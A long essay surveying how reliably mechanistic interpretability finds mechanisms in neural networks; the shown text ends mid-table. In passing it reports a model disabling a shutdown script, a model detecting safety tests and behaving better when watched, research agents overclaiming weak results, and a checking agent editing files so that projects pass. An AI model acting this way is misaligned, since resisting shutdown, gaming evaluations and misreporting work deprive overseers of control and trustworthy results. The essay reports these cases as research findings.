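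Some behaviours never get a mechanistic study because the team tries the simplest method first. For instance, to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning. They found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there without looking for a circuit. The case would therefore count as neither a success nor a failure in a tally of mechanisms.

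Such a tally could wrongly count other cases as successes. The DeepMind team's leading example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored zero for misbehaviour in safety tests because it often detected that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a pattern of activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had changed the behaviour with what the team calls a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

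An experienced team tried for years to reverse-engineer networks and was disappointed, which is evidence that the returns on that effort were low. Its pivot does not settle whether mechanisms exist, because most of the obstacles the team lists concern detection. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that do not go away, and networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which spoils the experiment. A network could be full of orderly mechanisms that these tools fail to find. The team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment.

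### Whether research agents help

Research agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run code and write up the results unaided, might weaken all of these filters. An agent could work through a random list of behaviours and log every failure. Career concerns and boredom would not affect which cases it pursued or reported.

Early evidence on the reliability of interpretability projects is discouraging. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 of them. Ten were code repositories by human researchers. Research agents produced the other 20, of which ten were replications of known results and ten were answers to open questions, such as which circuits in a model handle sarcasm. A second agent then read each project, reran its code and went through a checklist. Over 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80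 percent failed at least one coherence check, which covers whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

These headline rates make the projects look worse than they were. The checking agent examined each project three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of the three runs. If a sound project had a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a check in each run, it would fail that check 27 percent of the time over three independent runs, and each project faced many checks. One of the reproducibility checks was for redundant code, which has little to do with whether a finding is true. Still, three of the study's own researchers, serving as the human experts, agreed with the agent more than 80 percent of the time. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they did not.

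The individual cases are more informative about bias. One research agent tried to replicate the indirect object circuit and found that its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher on average. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating the published conclusion from its training data. Another agent proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although removing that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. A third calculated its main score on the first 20 examples and did not say so. Agents drew conclusions without enough justification in 23 percent of the projects.

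Bai and colleagues say that research agents often report positive results on weak evidence. They did not compare agents with people, so they do not show that agents overclaim more often. The checking agent had a similar weakness, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) predicts that research agents will make publication bias worse. The literature already favours positive results, and the paper argues that the bias grows when agents search that literature, when they turn mixed findings into a confident account, and when another language model judges the result. It multiplies assumed factors of 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for judging to get an overall amplification of about 2.18. The argument is plausible, but the number adds little to it because the factors are guesses informed by research on related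 problems, and nobody has measured them in a working research agent.

Agents do leave a record of their work. The checker could find the 20-example shortcut because the agents that Bai and colleagues used left behind their plans, code and intermediate results. A team that published all such records, including those from failed projects, would be reporting a real denominator, but people would still have to decide to publish them.

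### What gets written up

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called researchers' tendency to publish the studies that worked and put the others away the "file drawer problem". In the extreme case he described, journals publish only the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent stay in file drawers.

A single team can produce the same effect without hiding a whole study. In a 2011 paper on psychology, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many reasonable choices people make while collecting and analysing data. Trying several options and reporting only the one that worked raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent.

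Circuit research leaves plenty of room for such choices, because the researcher decides on the prompts, the replacement activations, the score and the size of the circuit. Switching the score from logits to probabilities can change which parts rank as important, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

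After finding the parts of a circuit that matter, researchers guess what each one does, test the guess, and try again if it fails. Sharkey and colleagues note that circuit papers rarely describe this loop and usually present only the final explanation, so readers can't tell whether it was the researchers' first idea or their fifteenth. A fifteenth idea might be correct, but it needs a test on fresh prompts more than a first idea does.

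Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in mechanistic interpretability, but researchers have found large effects in other fields. Chauhan cites a study by Annie Franco and colleagues (2014) of experiments run through a shared social-science programme. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss of null results therefore happened before a journal could reject them.

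*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites evidence that 96 percent of results in standard psychology papers were positive, compared with 44 percent in Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the outcome. Some of that gap may arise because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The paper's closest example to interpretability is a review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of those papers, 93 percent reported that the new method beat traditional ones, but 79 percent of those claims rested on weak comparisons.

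These figures do not transfer to interpretability. A null result in psychology usually means that a planned experiment did not find an effect, whereas a failed circuit search may end without a definite result. Interpretability researchers also have more places to mention failures than psychologists did in 1979. Lan and colleagues say that negative and partial results already circulate in blog posts, forum threads, chat servers and private messages. They add that this material is scattered and easily lost, so nobody can count it.

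The closest thing to an audit of the field, Lin and Liu's *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), addresses a different problem. It checks whether ten well-known papers state the assumptions under which an experiment identifies one mechanism as the cause. One such assumption is that patching a part does not activate another, normally inactive route to the same answer. None of the ten had a section on these assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu picked their main sample by hand and say that it cannot show how common the problem is. An audit of published papers also cannot show what went unpublished.

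To measure the bias, somebody would need a list of projects made as they started, like the one Franco and colleagues had. Training programmes could supply one. Nanda's team supervises projects in a programme called MATS and has described a few that worked. In one of them, the participants went through several failed methods and datasets before they found a combination that succeeded. If the programme published one line on the outcome of every project, readers could estimate the success rate better than they could from another dozen good case studies.

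Some failures do get published. The best known are the DeepMind team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means making a model lose a chosen piece of knowledge. Nanda says the technique is good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but works less well than much simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team cut back its work on autoencoders as a result.

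Publishing this result was useful and changed what other people work on, but it is weak evidence that mechanisms are either common or rare. The tests measured whether a tool beat its rivals at a practical task, and a feature could be part of the network's computation yet make a mediocre classifier. The result was also selected, because people wanted to read about a famous technique that had disappointed a large and respected team after a year's work. A student's failure, after three weeks, to explain how a small model forms plurals would attract less interest, and failures of that sort are the ones missing from the count of attempts.

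### Curve circuits and convenient specimens

Casper's sharpest criticism is of some of the field's founding work. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an article about a network that classifies photographs. They described neurons that respond to curves, and argued from the weights that the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors for edges and lines. They illustrated the circuits with images generated to activate each neuron strongly.

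Casper objects that a large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, and that the article presents a few that make sense without correcting for all the others it could have shown. He also finds the images unrepresentative, because pictures of randomly chosen neurons from similar networks are usually much murkier than the ones researchers publish. Finally, he points to other studies in which a convincing explanation of a few neurons later failed on new data, a danger that Olah and colleagues acknowledged.

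A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three. If only one group in a million looked meaningful by accident, there would still be about 166 of them. So if somebody searched for groups that look meaningful, finding one is poor evidence that it really is meaningful.

The objection is much weaker when researchers fix a hypothesis about the chosen circuit and then test it on new images or with new interventions, because the number of alternatives they considered beforehand does not affect that test. Later work on the curve detectors did this, and Casper himself calls it thorough enough to leave little plausible doubt. His criticism therefore applies to generalizing from a few attractive examples to how networks work in general, not to the claim that this network detects curves in roughly the way described.

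Defenders of such work can reply that a young science has to start with what it can study. One reader made this case in a comment on Casper's article, arguing that toy problems take few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers deal with one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can later discard the methods that do not scale. Casper answered that toy problems and cherry-picked tasks have helped make the field unproductive.

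Biologists have a well-known version of the defence, which the Danish physiologist August Krogh gave in 1929 when he wrote that for many problems there is some animal on which they can most conveniently be studied. The standard example is the squid, which has a nerve fibre so thick that researchers could put electrodes inside it and work out how nerves carry signals. The squid's convenience doesn't count against that discovery. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small and the curve detectors are good specimens. Researchers can use them to show that a kind of mechanism exists, to improve their methods, and to get ideas about what to look for elsewhere.

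But physiologists chose the squid's nerve fibre because it was half a millimetre thick, and they weren't trying to generalise about thickness. Interpretability researchers often choose a case because it looks understandable, and whether people can understand networks is what's in dispute. The more carefully they select for that, the less we can infer from their successes about the networks and behaviours they passed over. Krogh's principle also relies on someone later studying less convenient animals, as physiologists did with other nerves.

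## How often does inspection report a mechanism that is not there, or miss one that is?

Correcting for imperfect inspection requires both error rates, which researchers can estimate from networks whose contents they already know. The usual control for false positives is a network with random weights, and the control for misses is a network with a built-in mechanism. A less obvious error is reporting the wrong mechanism in a network that does have one.

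### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

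*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT, an early language model, that has random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the 5 percent significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could also predict the sentiment to some extent.

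These two results need different remedies. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove most of the correlations, but it won't explain the probe's success. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so the activations still depend on which words it contained, and a classifier can learn that some words go with bad reviews. The information is in the network, but this doesn't mean that the network works out the sentiment, so the paper recommends comparing the trained network with a random one of the same design. When the researchers did this for probes, some of the discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

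Sparse autoencoders do badly when trained models are compared with random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to three kinds of copy with random weights. In the first, they replaced every weight with a random number but preserved the mean and spread of each weight matrix. In the second, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training.

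A language model explained 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder after reading passages that activated them. It then used each explanation to tell passages with the right words marked from passages with the wrong words marked. Researchers often use scores from tests like this to show that an autoencoder's features are interpretable, because nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand.

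In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively poorly, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. The score does carry some information, since it fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared. A network with random weights scores higher than that because it still receives the same vector each time a given word appears.

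In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than in the random models, where they mostly responded to one word or a few. An explanation such as "responds to the word *river*" can be correct for a random network. It is a false positive only if someone takes it as evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score cannot show whether autoencoders find more in trained networks, not that they find nothing more.

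This is a serious problem for a success rate. If researchers counted every well-explained feature as a mechanism, they would count about as many in a large random network as in a trained one. The denominator in the correction formula for imperfect tests would then be close to zero, and researchers could infer almost nothing about prevalence from the number of mechanisms they found.

The usual claim about a circuit is less vulnerable to this problem. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so a researcher would have no behaviour to attribute to its attention heads. Wang and colleagues also reversed the trained model's preference by changing the signals that certain heads carried. Changing a feature that had a convincing label but no effect on the output would not have done this. The claim is weaker when the circuit is made of autoencoder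 features labelled by a language model, because interventions may show that a feature matters even though its label describes its role poorly.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the rivals. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check separately for "first without second" and "second without first". A mechanistic account should establish which method the network uses, and where in the network it is carried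 out.

The researchers tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per sub-network, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. This test is stricter because it involves interventions, but they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

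As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no account. No network had exactly one account by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent did by the second.

These numbers give reason to doubt claims to have found *the* mechanism, but they do not carry over directly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a sub-network can score perfectly by getting four cases right. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on many sentences and used it to predict which altered sentences would cause errors. Many rival accounts that fit one kind of test might fail another. The number of rivals also fell when Méloux and colleagues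 trained one network to compute up to four gates at once, and a language model has to perform far more than four tasks.

But there are signs that the problem persists in larger networks. When the same researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Other circuits must also perform almost as well as the one for years in GPT-2 small, since Shi and colleagues could remove so much of it with little loss.

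Some rival explanations may be true at the same time. If a network does the same job in two places, both mechanisms are real, and a researcher who finds one is mistaken only if they call it the sole mechanism. The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit are an example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that it mainly affects causal methods such as ablation.

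More flexible methods of matching networks to algorithms make it easier to find rival algorithms that fit the same network. To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, researchers often use an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually restrict the map to linear functions, which can only add up activations with fixed weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

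Intuitively, activations usually contain enough information to tell one input from another, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute whatever the algorithm requires from them. Inspection can therefore report the algorithm even in a network with random weights, because the map is carrying it out.

This result has little bearing on the indirect object circuit, because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole attention heads and did not train a map to find the variables. It shows that a match through a linear map is informative only if networks store their variables in a roughly linear way, which researchers have to establish separately. It does not show that linear maps can match a network to any mechanism. More complicated maps fit better, but a match through them is weaker evidence, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complicated the maps should be.

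Patching can mislead even without a map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that common interventions often push activations outside the range the network normally produces. This may be harmless, but it may also change the output by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A researcher who saw only the changed output could mistake that pathway for the mechanism the network normally uses.

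### When the analyst changes the answer

In 2024 Miller and colleagues showed that a given circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Researchers have since asked whether such choices also change which circuit they find.

Méloux and colleagues, whose 2026 study found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from resampled prompts, also varied the search settings. On the task of completing a year, they tried two settings on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta. One gave a circuit with 28 connections and the other a circuit with 10. The two circuits were almost equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

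The lowest overlap in that comparison, 0.071, was for indirect objects. But both circuits disagreed with the model on about 69 percent of prompts, so their low overlap is poor evidence about how many good circuits there are.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. At least some of the instability comes from the tools. When a connection's effect in GPT-2 small was measured exactly by patching, its standard deviation across prompts was typically about half its mean. With a fast approximation to patching, it was often larger than the mean.

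*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the largest test of the analyst's influence. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for some AI systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same description of a circuit. Following a preregistered plan, Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and varied the search method, the type of ablation, the source of replacement activations, the score, the rule for the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the prompt sample. Every option came from published code.

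One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed in 73.2 percent of pairs of circuits. The two most common statements were that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers (41 percent of circuits) and that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers (28 percent).

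Mahale also applied the program to random circuits of the same sizes.

| Comparison | Pairs of discovered circuits that differ | Pairs of random circuits that differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, with only the layers in the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are more consistent than random ones, so the searches do detect something about the network. Even then, more than a quarter of pairs of discovered circuits place the behaviour in different parts of the model. The first row shows random circuits as more consistent only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP in the model, so the program always describes it in the same way.

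This single-author preprint covers one task in one model. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but has not yet run it. The 73.2 percent probably overstates how often real analysts would disagree, because it counts every combination equally, whereas analysts tend to copy each other's settings. Also, about a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Circuits that small were about 51 percent accurate, and few researchers would publish one as an explanation. The figure is too low in another respect, because the statements are crude. Two analysts could agree on "late layers, sparse" and still disagree about what every part does.

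The opposite danger is to treat a difference between circuits as a difference between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed set, with three repeats of each, which gave 75 circuits.

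The models seem to copy rare and common words in much the same way, even though the circuits found for them differed and those for rarer words were larger. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, the connections that had seemed special to one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands. They call the apparent difference "phantom specialization", and they found the same pattern in a smaller study of how models match verbs to their subjects.

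If most of the variation in Mahale's circuits were of this kind, analysts would be describing one mechanism through different subsets of its connections, and the 73.2 percent would be much less troubling. Mahale replies that such circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences, but Mahale's circuits did not. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected from their accuracies alone.

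The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one relatively slow search method and chose its settings so that the circuits did most of what the model could do. Mahale pooled the results of faster methods, including many poor circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one of these faster methods recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of their larger models, while the slower method recovered 79 to 99 percent at the same circuit size. Circuits that barely do the task cannot all be versions of one mechanism. But poor circuits do not fully explain the low agreement, which stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where Mahale's circuits were about 95 percent accurate. Those circuits made their few errors on different sentences. They could share a core and differ in parts that matter only in close cases, though nobody has tested this.

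A partial remedy is to keep only the parts that turn up consistently. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and keeps a part if nearly every run includes it. Suppose each run drops each example with 90 percent probability, and a part appears in more than 95 percent of runs. If someone then changes five of the examples, 59 percent of runs (0.9⁵) will drop all five and give the same result as before. The change can affect at most the other 41 percent, so more than half of all runs will still include the part.

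On language tasks in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues obtained circuits that had up to 80 percent fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, and in Mahale's grid the sample of prompts was the choice that mattered least. Fixing it lowered the disagreement from 73.2 to 73.1 percent, while fixing the score, which mattered most, lowered it to 59.4 percent. A part can also be stable but wrong, for example if it responds to an irrelevant feature that all the examples share.

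### Networks with a built-in mechanism

One test for missed mechanisms uses the compiled transformers described earlier, made with a program called Tracr. Miller and colleagues showed that automated methods can recover such a circuit perfectly, but these networks are unusually tidy. Another test uses InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to follow a circuit specified in advance. Because their weights are learned, these networks are more like ordinary ones.

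*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran each of four automated search methods 30 times on each of ten InterpBench networks. Each method had to return a circuit with the same number of connections as the known one. The researchers then measured how often the returned circuit gave the same answers as the full network on new prompts. The table shows the averages for each method.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Worst network | Best network | Networks with an average of at least 95% |
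| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of patching each one | 25.8% | 99.7% | 8 of 10 |
| EAP-IG | Makes a more careful version of that estimate | 99.7% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| ACDC | Removes connections that have little effect when patched | 96.6% | 99.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Edge-SP | Learns which ones to keep by optimisation | 93.9% | 100% | 9 of 10 |

The high scores in the table measure how well the circuits reproduced behaviour, not whether they contained the built-in mechanism. The EAP-IG circuits matched the full network better than the known circuit did in nine of the ten networks, and equally well in the tenth. Those nine circuits must differ from the known circuit in at least some of their connections. A high score therefore does not rule out that a method has missed the intended mechanism and returned a rival.

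The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers fixed the circuit's size in advance and supplied prompts that isolated a single task. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar behaviour has to guess the size and may not know which prompts belong together.

The same paper tests whether faithfulness scores could be used to recognise a known circuit if a search found it. The researchers made altered versions of each circuit by replacing some of its parts, from one up to three-quarters of them, with parts from outside it. They then compared the known circuit with each altered version, and counted an error when the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts.

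The result depended on the ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 0 to 9.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the network. In those errors, the two circuits' accuracy differed by less than 0.4 percentage points on average in every network. When they set activations to zero, the error rate ranged from 0 to 77 percent. In one network, the score ranked a worse circuit above the correct one in 72 percent of comparisons, even though the worse circuit gave an average of 61 percentage points fewer matching answers.

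The researchers attribute these errors to the signals that ablation feeds into the circuit. A circuit normally receives input from the rest of the network. Ablation replaces that input, and the circuit that performs best with the replacements may not be the one that best matches the network in normal use. To test this, they took 100 of the errors and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that gave the better circuit the better score when restored, and the change held up on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per case, which partly explains the high success rate. But in 60 cases, restoring about a twentieth of the available groups of signals was enough.

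In ordinary language models, errors of this kind seem to be frequent but small. On four tasks that researchers had already studied in pretrained models, the score ranked the worse of two automatically discovered circuits first in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss of accuracy was less than 2 percentage points. These models have no built-in correct circuit to check against, so the comparison cannot show whether either circuit was right.

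Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether their method could have missed separate mechanisms for rare and common words, after it found none. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in all six. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the detection rate is 61 to 100 percent. This makes it less likely that the method missed a large difference between rare and common words, but it could have missed a subtler one.

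All of these tests concern algorithms that locate the relevant parts. Finding a mechanism also requires working out what those parts do, and there seems to be no comparable figure for how often people succeed at that. Casper's two public puzzles came close to providing one, since he knew what each network had been trained to compute, but nobody recorded how many people tried to solve them and gave up.

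## How often do parts of a network picked without regard to outcome have a clear function?

A few teams have avoided choosing their cases by examining every neuron or attention head in some part of a network, or by drawing a sample. In these surveys, the share of parts with a clear function ranges from about 0.3 percent to about 80 percent. The surveys cover different networks and kinds of parts, and they use very different standards. In most of them, a part has a clear function if a person or a language model can state what it responds to, which is much less than describing a mechanism.

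### Neurons in an image classifier

The earliest of these surveys covers InceptionV1, the photograph classifier in which Chris Olah's team found the curve detectors. Olah set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron. In 2020 the team published a paper sorting all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. They placed each neuron by looking at photographs that activated it, images generated to activate it, and its connections to the layers before and after.

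About 85 percent of the neurons in the first layer belong to two families, edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the survey. Neurons in the fifth layer were harder to sort. Some seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team had explained about 80 percent of the neurons in early vision and understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network "quite well". If early vision means the 1,056 neurons in the survey, about 845 of the 3,000 are in early vision, and the team understood about 24 percent of the neurons in the rest of the network.

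That drop is weak evidence that later neurons are harder to understand, because the team had spent less time on them. The team didn't pick the 1,056 neurons one by one, but they come from the early layers, which it studied first partly because they were easy to study.

The 80 percent is also the team's assessment of its own work, with no fixed threshold for success. Some neurons got whole articles and others a few minutes of study, and the team described many of its families as categories of convenience or said it had little confidence in them. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as the layer has neurons, which would make little sense if one label per neuron were enough.

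### Neurons in language models

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew neurons at random and rated them blind, to test whether a change to the MLPs would make neurons easier to interpret. The change makes strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer, so inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. They trained ordinary and modified models of five sizes, from one layer to 64, and drew 60 neurons from each model, plus 60 from a control model.

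For each neuron, one of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. The researcher then had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 percent of the modified ones. In the 64-layer models, the rates were 33 and 42 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of 60.

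The ordinary models are the better guide to typical neurons. For one model, a rate of 35 percent in 60 draws has a 95 percent Wilson interval of 24 to 48 percent. But the rate was similar at all five model sizes, which makes an estimate of about a third more credible. Blinding protects the comparison between the designs, but a rater who sees patterns too readily will still pass too many neurons from both, making both rates too high.

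A higher share of readable neurons may not mean that more of the computation is readable. With the suppression step alone, the modified models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by rescaling each layer's activations after that step. They suspect that rescaling lets through features spread thinly over many neurons, because it enlarges them again after suppression shrinks them. A rater who looks only at strong activations of single neurons won't see these features.

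Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to rate all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of when each neuron activates, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). A little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

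Some of the other 99.7 percent of neurons may still have a function that a person could state. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations against possible counterexamples. A correct explanation could also score low because GPT-4 failed at the prediction step. Including every neuron removes sampling error, but not the error from a method that misses many of the functions that exist.

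### Attention heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each feature in its dictionary is a long list of numbers, which they cut into slices, one for each head. They then estimated how much each head contributes to a feature:

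head's share = length of the head's slice / total length of all the slices

Robert Krzyzanowski examined the ten features with the highest share for each head. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The researchers concluded that about 90 percent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do at least two different jobs.

A head with two jobs may have two clear ones, so this result does not mean that only 10 percent of heads have a clear function. The features for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses. When the researchers ablated each head in that layer on made-up examples of each task, removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both. Some of the 14 heads may also have other jobs that did not show up among their ten leading features.

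Some heads already had published roles, and Krzyzanowski mostly did not know which, so they offered a rough check on what the survey missed. He identified two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. Some heads in the indirect object circuit did not show the roles that Wang and colleagues had given them. The researchers suggest that these may be secondary roles, in which case a survey of what heads mostly do and a study of one task could describe the same head differently and both be correct.

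### Features

Researchers at Anthropic compared features and neurons in 2023. Their model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, and their sparse autoencoder had 4,096 features. To avoid judging a unit only by its strongest activations, they divided its activation range into equal intervals and sampled passages from each. One of the researchers, who did not know which units were features, rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale. The scale covered how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the passages and the unit's effect on the next token.

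The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, well above the 8 that the team loosely considered "quite interpretable". Because the scoring also covered weaker activations, this is probably the best evidence that features are easier to label than neurons. The result is consistent with the 35 percent pass rate for neurons in the earlier study, because a median of 0 only requires at least half of the neurons to score 0.

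The team removed 168 features that never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 that activated less than once in a million. Leaving out the 168 is reasonable, but the 292 do activate, and almost no features that rare were interpretable. The 292 make up 7 percent of the features that ever activate, so an interpretability rate of 80 percent without them would fall to 74 percent if all of them counted as uninterpretable.

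Kissane and colleagues randomly sampled 30 features from each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers, excluding features that never activated, and judged each one from a page of examples and statistics. On average, they found 80 percent of a layer's sample interpretable, ranging from 60 percent in one layer to 97 percent in three others. In one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the share was 66 percent.

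The layers probably do differ, even with only 30 draws, because the interval runs from 42 to 75 percent for the lowest layer and from 83 to 99 percent for the best ones. A bigger concern is that Connor Kissane both trained the GPT-2 small autoencoders and evaluated them, and the team warns that human judgement may be flawed.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable hand-rated share for sparse autoencoders or transcoders in 2025 or 2026. Dictionaries can now contain millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to write the labels and proposes five new ways to score them. But an average score does not give the share of features with a clear function, and Heap and colleagues found that it may not even distinguish a trained model from a random one. The best available shares for features are therefore two years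 old and come from models that were small for their time.

### How the cut-off sets the rate

The table compares the surveys that produced a percentage.

| Parts examined | What counted as a success | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,056 neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 | The team judged that it understood the neuron | About 80% |
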